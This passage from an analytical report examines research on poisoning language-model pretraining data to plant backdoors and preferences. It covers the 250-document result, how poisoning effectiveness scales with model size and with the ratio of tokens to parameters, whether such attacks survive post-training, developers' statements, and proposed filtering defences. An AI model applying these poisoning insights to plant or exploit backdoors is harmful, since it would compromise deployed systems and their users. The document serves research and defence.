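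Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agents, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, their largest and most vulnerable model had 25 training tokens per parameter, while their smallest and least vulnerable had 167. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 214, which is closer to the smallest model's ratio. The prediction is reasonable if model size alone caused the trend, but if the falling ratio of tokens to parameters also contributed, it may not hold for models trained the way developers now train them.

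In the brand-preference experiments of Graf and colleagues, by contrast, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so extending this trend to frontier models is at least as risky as extending the opposite one.

Other researchers doubt that the 250-document result reveals much about deployed systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this argument about data theft by frontier models. Souly and colleagues partly agree, noting in their ethics statement that they demonstrated no attack that survives realistic post-training. This objection is stronger than any doubt about the power law, because an error in the exponent might raise the estimate from 250 documents to 800 or 3,000, while going from an attack that produces gibberish to a useful attack on a finished agent could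 change it by a factor of hundreds.

### What developers and public bodies have said

Anthropic published its account of the study in October 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In that account, Anthropic described the trend as uncertain for larger models and more harmful behaviours. It called for more work on defences but announced no change to how it collects or filters its own data.

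Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into a corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer. This argument is only partly convincing. Developers split long pages into separate training sequences, so one long page could provide many exposures, but they might fall close together in training. In the Pythia runs, concentrating poison in fewer batches made each poisoned sample less effective. A filter could also remove the whole page at once.

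In 2026, Hu and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, recommended more specifically that developers treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, suggest that developers could filter user comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls to find newly added comments. These proposals do not describe what companies do.

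Among public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute co-ran the original experiments and supplied the poisoned data for *Gaperon*. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, highlights the 250-document result as evidence against relying on larger datasets to dilute poison. The main 2025 edition came out in January, nine months before that result was published, so the survey probably means a later update.
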